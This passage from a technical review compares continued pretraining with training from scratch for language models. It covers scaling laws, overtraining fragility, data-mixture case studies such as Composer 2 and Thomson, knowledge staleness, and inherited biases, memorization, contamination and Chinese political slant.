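To compare the two routes, Liew and Kato added a term for model size. Their fitted formulas for a model of N parameters stacked to 2N, and for a model of size 2N trained from scratch, are:

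L_grown = 33.394 · D₁^(−0.087) · D₂^(−0.119 + 0.003 log D₁) + 22.471 · N^(−0.173) + 0.041

L_scratch = 10.383 · D^(−0.092) + 10.085 · (2N)^(−0.105) + 0.041

Suppose a developer has a 100-billion-parameter model and wants one twice as large. Let the old model have trained on D tokens, and let both the grown model and the fresh one now train on D tokens. The formulas give:

| D | Loss of grown model | Loss from scratch |
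|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 12 trillion | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 100 trillion | 1.31 | 1.23 |

Growing an existing model is the better choice below about 12 trillion tokens, and training from scratch is better above that. Liew and Kato put the threshold at 13 trillion. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the existing model. If that were included, growth would use one and a half times as much compute as starting from scratch, and the two would still perform equally well at 12 trillion tokens.

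That number is too uncertain to plan a training run around. The paper gives α₃ to only one significant digit, and raising it from 0.003 to 0.0031 moves the tie from 12 trillion tokens to about 0.8 trillion. The printed coefficients also predict some of the paper's own measurements poorly. For a one-billion-parameter model grown from half that size, with 74 billion tokens in the first stage and 258 billion in the second, they predict a loss of 1.93, but the measured loss was 2.16. That error is larger than any difference in the table. The unrounded coefficients may be more accurate, but the example would still extrapolate from models a hundred times smaller.

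The direction of the result is better supported. When Liew and Kato grew a model from 0.5 billion to one billion parameters, it at first outperformed a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, but later fell behind. They could not confirm the law's stronger prediction that a base model with less pretraining will eventually beat one with more. In their longest runs at this size, the base model with the most pretraining was still slightly ahead, and in much smaller models random variation hid any difference.

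For continued pretraining, the case for restarting is much weaker. The fitted exponent for training on code from scratch is 0.113, only slightly larger than the 0.098 for a model already trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The two curves would meet eventually, but α₃ is rounded to 0.001 here, too coarsely to tell whether they would meet at a feasible number of tokens. The 13-trillion figure doesn't apply because it describes a model that has doubled in size.

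### Overtrained models are harder to fine-tune

Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to different pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. Before tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, which put it level with a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Models with seven billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

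The team then trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this with an approximation for small changes:

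rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Here Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. The same change raises the pretraining loss more in a narrow valley (high κ) than in a wide one. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning makes Δ smaller, but the network usually learns less from the new data.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) later reproduced the effect in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, but they attribute it more to the fall in the learning rate at the end of pretraining than to the number of tokens. In SmolLM3, which trained at a constant rate for most of its run, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose sharply, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose with it. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. In the small models of Springer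 and colleagues, the rate always fell to zero, yet longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. But a longer run with a gradual decay also includes more steps at low rates, so this result doesn't settle the cause either.

If the learning rate is the main cause, a developer can address the problem without restarting. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with a method that favors wide valleys in the loss. When fine-tuned on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a model that had gone through ordinary mid-training. Developers of new models can also shorten the learning-rate decay or leave it out, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* did with one-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

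Overtraining can also be worthwhile. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models that may answer a question several times and count as right if any answer is right. With a fixed amount of compute for answering, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The best choice was a small, heavily overtrained model, even after fine-tuning, although the overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. All their models had fewer than one billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the result of Springer and colleagues, who compared checkpoints of the same model. Someone choosing between two such checkpoints may still do better with the earlier one.

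### Reasons that loss curves do not show

Some reasons to restart have little to do with how fast the loss falls, such as wanting a new tokenizer. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and a new vocabulary leaves many of those rows without a matching token. A developer can keep the other layers and train new rows, so changing the tokenizer doesn't strictly require a restart. But the rest of the network was trained on text split the old way, and none of the experiments above measured how much of that training would remain useful after the change. The case for switching is strongest when the old tokenizer breaks the target language into many small fragments, because every document then takes more computation to process for as long as the model is in use.

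A new architecture is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least if the new network resembles part of the old one. In Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, the researchers pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it in several different ways, and trained what was left on 50 billion more. They compared each result with a model of the same design trained from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. Average accuracy on eight tests was:

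| What they removed | Reused weights | Scratch, 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers (Minitron method) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Channels within layers (FLAP method) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights (Wanda method) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Reusing a large model is clearly better for someone who already has it. If they would have to train it first, the better choice depends on how much of its structure the smaller model keeps. When whole layers were removed, the resulting model performed worse than one trained from scratch on the same total number of tokens. Training from scratch also took less compute, because the model was small throughout. These experiments did not test designs that can copy nothing from the old network, such as one with a different kind of layer.

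Starting from scratch is the only straightforward way to guarantee that a model has never trained on certain data. For example, a researcher who wants to test whether a model can forecast the events of 2025 needs one trained only on text written before that year. Developers may also need to exclude confidential documents, text they have no right to use, or the questions that will be used to test the model, and some want to filter out dangerous material from the start. Continued pretraining can make such material harder to extract, but the model will still have trained on it. Even when starting from scratch, the guarantee depends on how well the developer controls the new data.

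An unknown lineage rules out that guarantee and makes the technical choice harder. Liew and Kato's law requires D₁, the number of tokens in the first stage, and the risk of forgetting in fine-tuning seems to depend on how the learning rate fell during the first run. A company that downloads a renamed model may know neither. It also can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the answers.

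### Choosing a route

If a trustworthy model of about the right size and design already exists, a developer with a limited budget should usually continue training it. Gupta and colleagues found that the old weights still gave an advantage after more than 200 billion new tokens, or about 500 per parameter. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, reused weights kept a lead through 500 billion tokens of retraining, a little over 100 per parameter, though the lead shrank. Most companies that adapt an open-weight model plan to train it on far fewer tokens per parameter. If the adapted model turns out to be fragile in post-training, a lower fine-tuning rate, an earlier checkpoint or a short stage like the one Watts and colleagues used would cost much less than a new pretraining run.

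Training from scratch is a serious option when the new run would be at least as long as the old one, especially if the model also needs to be larger. It makes even more sense if the developer would otherwise have to pay for the first run too, or expects to build several later models on the result. Before committing, the developer can train small models both ways on the intended data, using several training lengths, and see whether the results are converging. These tests would be a better guide than coefficients fitted to someone else's data.

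A requirement that the model has never been trained on certain material overrides these calculations. If a developer can't find an existing model whose documented training history meets this requirement, they have to train from scratch, even if the new model ends up with a higher loss.

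## What does a new data mixture add, and what does it cost?

New data can make a model much better at one kind of work. But a higher score after continued pretraining may come from the extra training, or from the post-training that usually follows, rather than from the new data.

### Composer 2: a model trained on more code

Composer 2, released in March 2026, is a coding agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase until it has finished a task. To choose a starting model, Cursor measured each candidate's coding knowledge, its ability to track a changing state and its perplexity on Cursor's own code, and considered how efficiently it would run. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

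Continued pretraining had three phases. The first used most of the compute and trained on code-heavy text in sequences of 32,000 tokens. The second was shorter and raised the sequence length to 256,000 tokens. The third was a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's own code fell log-linearly, by about the same amount with each doubling of training. The model then went through large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

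A lower loss on code is useful only if the finished agent works better. Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. The team ran its continued-pretraining recipe at three levels of compute, each a fixed multiple of the one before, then gave the three checkpoints the same small round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints with a lower loss after fine-tuning earned a higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, concludes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent, but three checkpoints are weak evidence for "reliably". The amount of code, the compute and the loss also changed together, so the test supports training for longer on this mixture but can't show that this mixture is better than another.

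The finished model improved on Kimi K2.5 in all three of the published benchmarks. Where two scores appear for Kimi, the first comes from Cursor's own test setup and the second from Kimi's developer:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 / 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 / 50.8 | 61.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the gain is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi score one uses. Scores evidently depend a lot on the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions, and Composer 2 was trained with Cursor's version during reinforcement learning. The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks are longer and vaguer than those in public tests, with a median of 181 changed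 lines compared with 7 to 10. That probably makes them more realistic, but they are also the tasks closest to what Composer 2 trained on. All three benchmarks test coding, so they don't measure what the model may have lost elsewhere.

### How much comes from training longer?

A much clearer experiment came from the chip company NVIDIA. Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, started with a 15-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They gave it 300 billion more in a series of different mixtures, including the original one. Nearly all the text came from the original sources. The only new material was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers on general knowledge, reasoning, science, code and chat. The score is the average of four tests, covering exam questions, common sense, Python programming and mathematics in Spanish, Japanese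 and Thai:

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Old mixture | 51.5 |
| Old mixture with questions and answers throughout | 53.4 |
| Old mixture, with questions and answers only in the last 50 billion tokens | 54.3 |
| Better-chosen sources in both stages | 55.4 |
| Same, with the learning rate ending at 1% of its starting value instead of zero | 55.7 |
| Same, with an earlier switch to the second stage | 56.1 |

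The model gained 7.2 points. Training for longer on the old mixture added 2.6, better data in a better order added 3.9 with the same compute and learning-rate schedule, and the last two adjustments added 0.7. The data mattered more than the length of the run. With the full recipe, 100 billion tokens gave a score of 55.0, compared with 51.5 from 300 billion tokens of the old mixture. Going from 300 billion tokens to a trillion added only another 0.7 points.

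The order of the data had a large effect, so the recipe uses two mixtures in sequence. The first is close to the original mixture but weighted towards better sources. The second includes the questions and answers and more text on the model's weak subjects. The switch comes when the learning rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, which with the team's cosine schedule is after about 213 of the 300 billion tokens. When the team used the second mixture from the first step, the score was 52.8, or 3.3 points below the best result.

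Parmar and colleagues started the new run at a learning rate of 4.5×10⁻⁵, where the first run had ended, and found that any warm-up lowered the scores. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that models learn too little without it. The results probably differ because their models had to learn a new dataset or a new language, while the NVIDIA model was trained mostly on familiar sources. Restoring the old optimizer state made almost no difference, so anyone working from downloaded weights loses little by not having it.

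The team chose each setting using the same four tests it used to report the final gain, so some of the 4.6 points over the old mixture may come from selecting runs that scored well by chance. The question-and-answer examples in the new mixture also resemble the tests in form. Post-training would supply similar examples, so part of the advantage might disappear in a finished assistant. Despite its title, the paper compares the new mixture with longer training on the old data, not with a model retrained from scratch.

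### Thomson: legal text and its side effects

The legal model from Thomson Reuters is a harder case to interpret because it went through so many stages. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started with Qwen 3.5, a finished assistant with 397 billion parameters. They first edited its weights and used preference training to change its political and social values, which produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. They then applied continued pretraining, followed by two rounds of preference training and two of reinforcement learning.

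The new mixture had 200 billion tokens, selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion. Roughly a third came from the company's own documents, such as case law, contracts, regulatory filings and news. Another third was synthetic text made by rewriting those documents in other formats. The rest was general replay data from DatologyAI, a data-curation company. In tests on smaller models, DatologyAI's selection outperformed a public replay set by an average of 5.4 points on three coding benchmarks. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that the company has used under 10% of its content so far.

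Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run cost less than $450,000 in processor time and the whole project about $40 million. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* describes the $40 million as the cost of three months' training, but that figure also covers staff, legal experts, suppliers and a longer period of research. Continued pretraining used 128 processors for about 12 days, or 41% of the run's processor-hours, and reinforcement learning used most of the rest. The team's estimate of 2.5×10²³ operations for continued pretraining looks too high, because it assumes that the processors ran at 85% of their theoretical peak. The usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 2×10²², a twelfth as much, so the processor-hours are a safer guide to the cost.

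Training on the new text damaged the assistant. Lower learning rates, shorter runs and training only a small set of added weights reduced the damage, but the model also learned less about law. After post-training, none of the resulting models was better at law or at general tasks than one that had skipped continued pretraining.

The team's answer was to train hard and then average the new weights with the old ones:

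θ_merged = (1 − m) θ_before + m θ_after

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and m, between 0 and 1, is the share taken from the newly trained version. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates, four run lengths from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and many values of m. They gave every merged model the same amount of post-training. Long runs at a high learning rate, merged with a small m, gave the best results on both legal and general tests. These models also beat the one that skipped continued pretraining, so continued pretraining did help, but only when combined with merging.

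The published scores for the three models show where the final version gained and lost:

| Test | Qwen 3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
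| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting, but in their scores Thomson is also 2.5 points below Qwen on factuality and on adversarial testing, and 6.4 points below it on robustness. The robustness tests check whether a model refuses to rely on an overruled precedent when a user pushes it to, and whether it notices that a legal question lacks necessary facts. In the smaller version of Thomson, coding also fell, from 39.8 to 37.4, but robustness rose from 48.7 to 56.3, so the loss in coding looks more consistent.

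Most of these losses appeared in Snowdon, before any training on the new mixture and its legal text. Coding had already dropped by 3 of its 4 points, and scores for factuality, robustness and adversarial testing were all lower in Snowdon than in the final model. Post-training can also cause losses. On a separate set of development tests, the first round of preference training after the merge lowered coding performance by 2.9%. The final scores therefore can't isolate any harm the legal text did to coding.

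It is also unclear how much of the legal gain comes from knowing more law. The largest improvements were in carrying out legal work, although Thomson Reuters credits its decades of proprietary content. Thomson scored 85.7 on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, up from Qwen's 70.6, and 56.3 on a test of final contract review, up from 40.9. On multiple-choice questions, it scored slightly below Qwen on law-school exams (82.9 against 83.5) but higher on the bar exam (90.8 against 86.8). This suggests that reinforcement learning on long professional tasks produced much of the gain.

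Some of the company's favourite comparisons reflect differences in search access as well as training. Kardos-Nyheim reports that the claims in Thomson's research reports matched their cited sources much more often than those of two leading models, with scores of 0.83 against 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson searched the company's legal databases, while the other two searched the open web. When Qwen and Thomson wrote legal research reports with the same tools, their overall scores were 87.3 and 88.9. Kardos-Nyheim also calls the instruction-following score the clearest evidence that specialization did not narrow the model. That score is good evidence that instruction following improved, but it provides little evidence about coding or factuality.

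### Which knowledge stays current?

An accurate legal document can also be out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing in the text of an old ruling shows that a later court has overruled it, so they rely on searches at the time of the question as well as on training. Li and colleagues used monthly updates to test how well training alone keeps a model current, in a benchmark they call TiC-LM.

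For each monthly version of their 3-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues measured the loss on text from before, during and after the latest month in its training data. The table shows how far these losses were above those of a model trained from scratch on every month up to July 2024. A negative number means that the updated model did better. In each cell, the first figure is for updates with only new web pages, and the second is for updates with half old pages:

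| Test text | Earlier months | Latest month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | 0.082 → 0.007 | −0.011 → 0.007 | 0.145 → 0.151 |
| News pages | 0.071 → 0.005 | −0.001 → 0.000 | 0.099 → 0.099 |
| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.026 → 0.029 | 0.072 → 0.073 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged passages | 0.026 → 0.017 | 0.031 → 0.027 | 0.056 → 0.055 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.017 → 0.027 | 0.045 → 0.065 | 0.142 → 0.158 |
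| Mathematics answers | 0.048 → 0.000 | 0.030 → −0.008 | 0.013 → −0.011 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 → 0.020 | −0.002 → 0.032 | 0.175 → 0.189 |

The last column is a rough measure of how quickly knowledge goes stale. Programming knowledge goes stale fastest, and mathematics hardly does. On documentation for PyTorch versions released after its training data ended, a model without replay gave the correct token a typical probability about 16% lower than the fully informed model did. The Wikipedia scores cover only proper nouns, to focus on facts. Even for passages that had not changed, the gap on later months was 0.056, so changed facts explain only part of the 0.072 gap in the row above.

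Replay is most useful for old web pages and news, where it removes nearly all the forgetting while barely reducing performance on current material. It helps with mathematics in every period, because the older crawls contained the most useful text on it. On Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, replay made the model worse in every period, as it did on PyTorch. A developer who cares mainly about fast-changing software might therefore want less replay than one who cares about mathematics.

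The model retained Wikipedia facts fairly well even without replay. Its performance on a given month's facts often peaked years after it had trained on that month's web pages. Li and colleagues suggest that lasting facts keep appearing in later crawls, and that some of what the model forgets about old pages is incidental, such as their formatting. A rising loss on old text is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a model has forgotten.

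These experiments also do not show whether an updated model gives the new answer when asked. It may assign a higher probability to a new office-holder's name in an article and still name the old one in conversation. Li and colleagues looked for accuracy-based tests, but at this scale the results were too noisy to be useful. They propose adding dates to training documents, which might help a model tell an old fact from a current one, but they have not tested this.

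### The missing control runs

To separate the possible causes of a gain, a developer needs three versions of the same starting model. One gets no further pretraining, one trains further on old or general text, and one trains for equally long on the new mixture. All three then go through identical post-training. If S is the score at the end,

effect of extra training = S(old text) − S(no further pretraining)

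effect of new data = S(new mixture) − S(old text)

The effect of post-training is the difference between the first version's final score and the score of the original model. The published cases supply different parts of this comparison:

| Case | Version without further pretraining | Equal training on old or general text |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Parmar and colleagues | Yes, before post-training | Yes, before post-training |
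| Thomson | Yes, with post-training | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, before post-training | Partly, by varying the share of old text |

Nobody outside Cursor can tell how much of Composer 2's 25-point gain on CursorBench came from the code and how much from reinforcement learning. To test the value of the code itself, Cursor's experiment with the smaller Qwen model needed only one more checkpoint, trained on general text for as long as the largest run and then given the same reinforcement learning. The same test for Thomson would need a model trained on 200 billion tokens of general text, with no legal documents. By the Thomson team's own estimate, repeating the entire final run that way would cost less than $450,000, about 1% of what the company spent on the project.

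## Which flaws does the continued model inherit from the old one?

When continued pretraining begins, the new model has every flaw of the old one. Which flaws remain at the end depends largely on whether they are in the design or the weights. Training doesn't change the design, so flaws in parts such as the tokenizer remain. It changes the weights at every step, so flaws there can weaken (dilution) or disappear (removal), though they can also persist at full strength. Removal is hard to establish, because a flaw that doesn't show up in one test may appear with a different prompt or after more training.

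### Flaws in the design

A continued run normally keeps the old tokenizer, vocabulary and arrangement of layers, because the old weights fit only those. Next-token training doesn't change the tokenizer, so one that cuts an ordinary Thai word into six fragments will still do so after another trillion tokens of Thai, though the model will get better at predicting the fragments.

An inherited design is also easy to recognize. Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as a self-developed Japanese model with about 700 billion parameters. BestHub's *Japan’s ‘Self‑Developed’ 700B AI Model* reports that within hours, developers opened the model's configuration file and found the name of DeepSeek V3's architecture. BestHub concludes that the model is a fine-tuned DeepSeek V3. That may well be right, but the file alone shows only a shared design, because anyone can train the same architecture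 from random weights. A model trained that way would have DeepSeek V3's design limits but not the biases or memorized text in DeepSeek V3's weights.

### Does a flaw follow the base or the recipe?

Comparing a continued model with the original shows whether a flaw is still there but not why. A continued model that repeats a stereotype may have kept it from the old weights or learned it from the new text. To separate these causes, a researcher can take two base models, A and B, train each with two recipes, 1 and 2, and measure the flaw F in all four results:

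effect of base = ½ [(F_A1 + F_A2) − (F_B1 + F_B2)]

effect of recipe = ½ [(F_A1 + F_B1) − (F_A2 + F_B2)]

Suppose the two models built on base model A repeat the stereotype in 30% and 28% of answers, and the two built on base model B in 10% and 8%. The rate then differs by 20 percentage points between bases and by 2 between recipes, so the flaw comes mainly from the base. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much of the difference is noise.

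*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a crossed test for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those people make. In the example of anchoring, a model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, and one of two versions of the question first mentions 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

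The team used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets originally used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. They then treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked whether the points grouped more naturally by base model or by instruction data. One measure was the silhouette score. For each model it is

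s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means almost no grouping.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
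| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, and only the grouping by base was statistically significant in this analysis. When Itzhak and colleagues used separate scores for each test scenario, both groupings were significant, but the base still mattered more. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But 0.104 is a low silhouette score, and models with the same base were only 11% closer than models with different bases. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the test can't show that their pretraining data caused the whole difference.

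The base models showed little of some of these biases. One test covered belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original fine-tuning and −0.32 after, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the team swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. A base model can apparently carry a tendency that appears only after post-training, so finding no bias in a base model is weak evidence that models trained from it will have none.

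This is fairly good evidence that cognitive biases persist through fine-tuning, but only indirect evidence about continued pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on about 350,000 examples. They saw the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, so training only added weights can't fully explain the result. But continued pretraining usually changes all the weights over billions of tokens, which gives it far more opportunity to weaken a bias. No one seems to have published a crossed test that uses continued pretraining instead of fine-tuning.

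### Memorized text and benchmark answers

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, including private details and copyrighted passages, but they forget some of it as training continues. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measured this by adding a batch of unseen text to a model's training data and testing how much the model still remembered later. The share fell but levelled off above zero, and larger models forgot less. The model may have been able to predict some of the remaining text without ever seeing it.

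Benchmark answers give a clearer measure, because researchers can compare the scores with those of a model that never saw the answers. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted the questions and answers from four benchmarks into OLMo's training data, four times each. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but much of that gain disappeared as training continued on other text.

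*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication with seven benchmarks and different numbers of repetitions. After the contamination ended, the model trained for five times the compute-optimal number of tokens, or roughly 100 tokens per parameter. The effect was still statistically significant for answers seen 144 times and for those seen the fewest times, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically, in difficulty or otherwise. If so, those differences could also have contributed to the result for 144 repetitions.

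Commercial continued-pretraining runs are often much shorter than this. Thomson's used 200 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter for a model with 397 billion parameters, and about 12 per parameter active at a time. A developer who starts from a contaminated model should therefore assume that part of the score inflation will carry over. Comparing the continued model with the original doesn't reveal the inflation, since both were trained on the answers.

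How quickly a model forgets a passage depends partly on how it learned the passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares duplicated and rare passages across the Pythia research models. Gradients from other training text often pulled in a different direction from those of the duplicated passages, which caused the models to forget those passages. The researchers think this is why a model needs to see them many times to memorize them. The same conflict between gradients can raise the loss on an old task during continued pretraining.

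Removing duplicates from the data before training reduces memorization more reliably than waiting for the model to forget. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work in which models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text a tenth as often. A developer who continues training an existing model can deduplicate only the new text.

Memorized text can also come back. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tested whether personal information could be extracted from models at successive checkpoints. Some details that were extracted early on became unavailable and then reappeared at later checkpoints. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that the text has been removed, and the same attempt may succeed on the next version of the model. There is strong evidence that continued pretraining dilutes memorized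 text, but not that it removes the text completely.

Replay may slow this dilution. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) had a model generate text, then penalized changes to its predictions on that text during further training. This nearly eliminated forgetting without any of the original data. The penalty applies to errors as well as useful knowledge, so it probably also protects any false statements or private details in the generated text, though the experiments didn't test whether such flaws survive. Marek and colleagues also found that, even with this kind of replay, a model with little spare capacity can't absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. A small, heavily trained model may therefore lose more memorized text, but the developer can't choose what it loses.

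The evidence is thinner for outdated and false facts. The monthly updates by Li and colleagues suggest that new text dilutes them, but an updated model may still give the old answer. Training may even reinforce a false claim if the new text keeps repeating it.

### Political slant

The slant of an adapted model matters most to companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, tested four such models with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On the ten most sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5, the model behind Composer 2, replaced much of its answer with official Chinese messaging 41% of the time in English and 83% in Mandarin. Qwen 3.5, the starting point for Thomson, did so about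 14% of the time in both languages. CEIAS did not test Composer 2 or Thomson. It reached the four models through a service whose providers may add their own instructions, so the weights may not account for all of these results.

Much of a model's political slant seems to come from post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on a scale built from US election surveys. The base versions were all near the political centre, while the assistant versions were close to strong Democrats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives similar evidence for Chinese politics. The researchers adjusted the Qwen2.5 base model until its internal activity matched the assistant's on harmless text. The two models still differed sharply on politically sensitive questions about China, and the same procedure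 with Llama 2 produced no such gap.

A developer who starts from a base model can probably avoid much of this slant, but perhaps not all. The same detection method flagged China-sensitive topics in an older DeepSeek base model. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text available for training, so a model could acquire a slant before any post-training.

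Few studies measure slant in models after continued pretraining. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) tested 25 models on 300 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Four were Japanese models that companies had made by continuing to pretrain Qwen on Japanese text. The share of answers containing a refusal or a stock reservation, such as "as an AI language model", averaged 54% across the nine Qwen models tested, with a range from 30% to 67%. The share was 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7% for the four Japanese models, and averaged 5.8% across four versions of Llama.

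These results suggest that the slant weakened in most of the Japanese models and persisted in some. But Ito and Takaguchi withheld the models' names, so readers can't compare each model with the Qwen version it came from. Continued pretraining on Japanese text can't by itself explain why one model scored 0% and another 35.7%, since all four had it. A model might also refuse some of the questions for ordinary safety reasons, because they were requests for help with spreading false information. Llama 2 13B, for example, refused 21.3% of the time.

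Refusal counts also miss slanted answers. One Japanese model, asked about Taiwan, said the island was an inseparable part of China. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a Qwen model answered all 32 political questions in Chinese, but 94% of its answers used official framing. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove the slant. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), community models were still biased about Taiwan after their makers had edited the weights to stop refusals, and the bias depended on whether the question used Simplified or Traditional characters.

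In a later study of Southeast Asian models, *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, Ito and Takaguchi looked beyond refusals and used another language model to judge whether answers avoided the question. The original Qwen was closest to official narratives, and several of the derived models were further from them. The Japanese company Sakana AI reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 34.1% on the company's own test of political neutrality before adaptation and 56.3% after. Sakana tuned the model specifically to reduce refusals and bias, and it does not describe this work as continued pretraining.

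Other studies approximate parts of a crossed test, but use fine-tuning instead of continued pretraining. DeepSeek fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave these models 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. The Qwen versions censored 0.26% to 0.30% of them and the Llama versions 0.15% to 0.25%. The choice of base model made almost no difference to the censorship rate, but the researchers counted only refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed subtler slant.

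CTGT tried the opposite combination, training an American model on the outputs of a Chinese one. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the resulting model did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship on 152 pairs of questions. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, writes in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that it still behaved like its American base, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. But the training examples were about finance, so they were unlikely to change the model's political answers. For the same reason, training a Chinese model on finance or code probably won't remove its political slant.

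No published comparison isolates the effect of continued pretraining on inherited Chinese slant. Models from the Swallow project (2026), a Japanese research group, would come close. Its Qwen3 Swallow 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B start from the same base model, but Swallow adds continued pretraining and uses different post-training. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a third version with Swallow's post-training but no continued pretraining.

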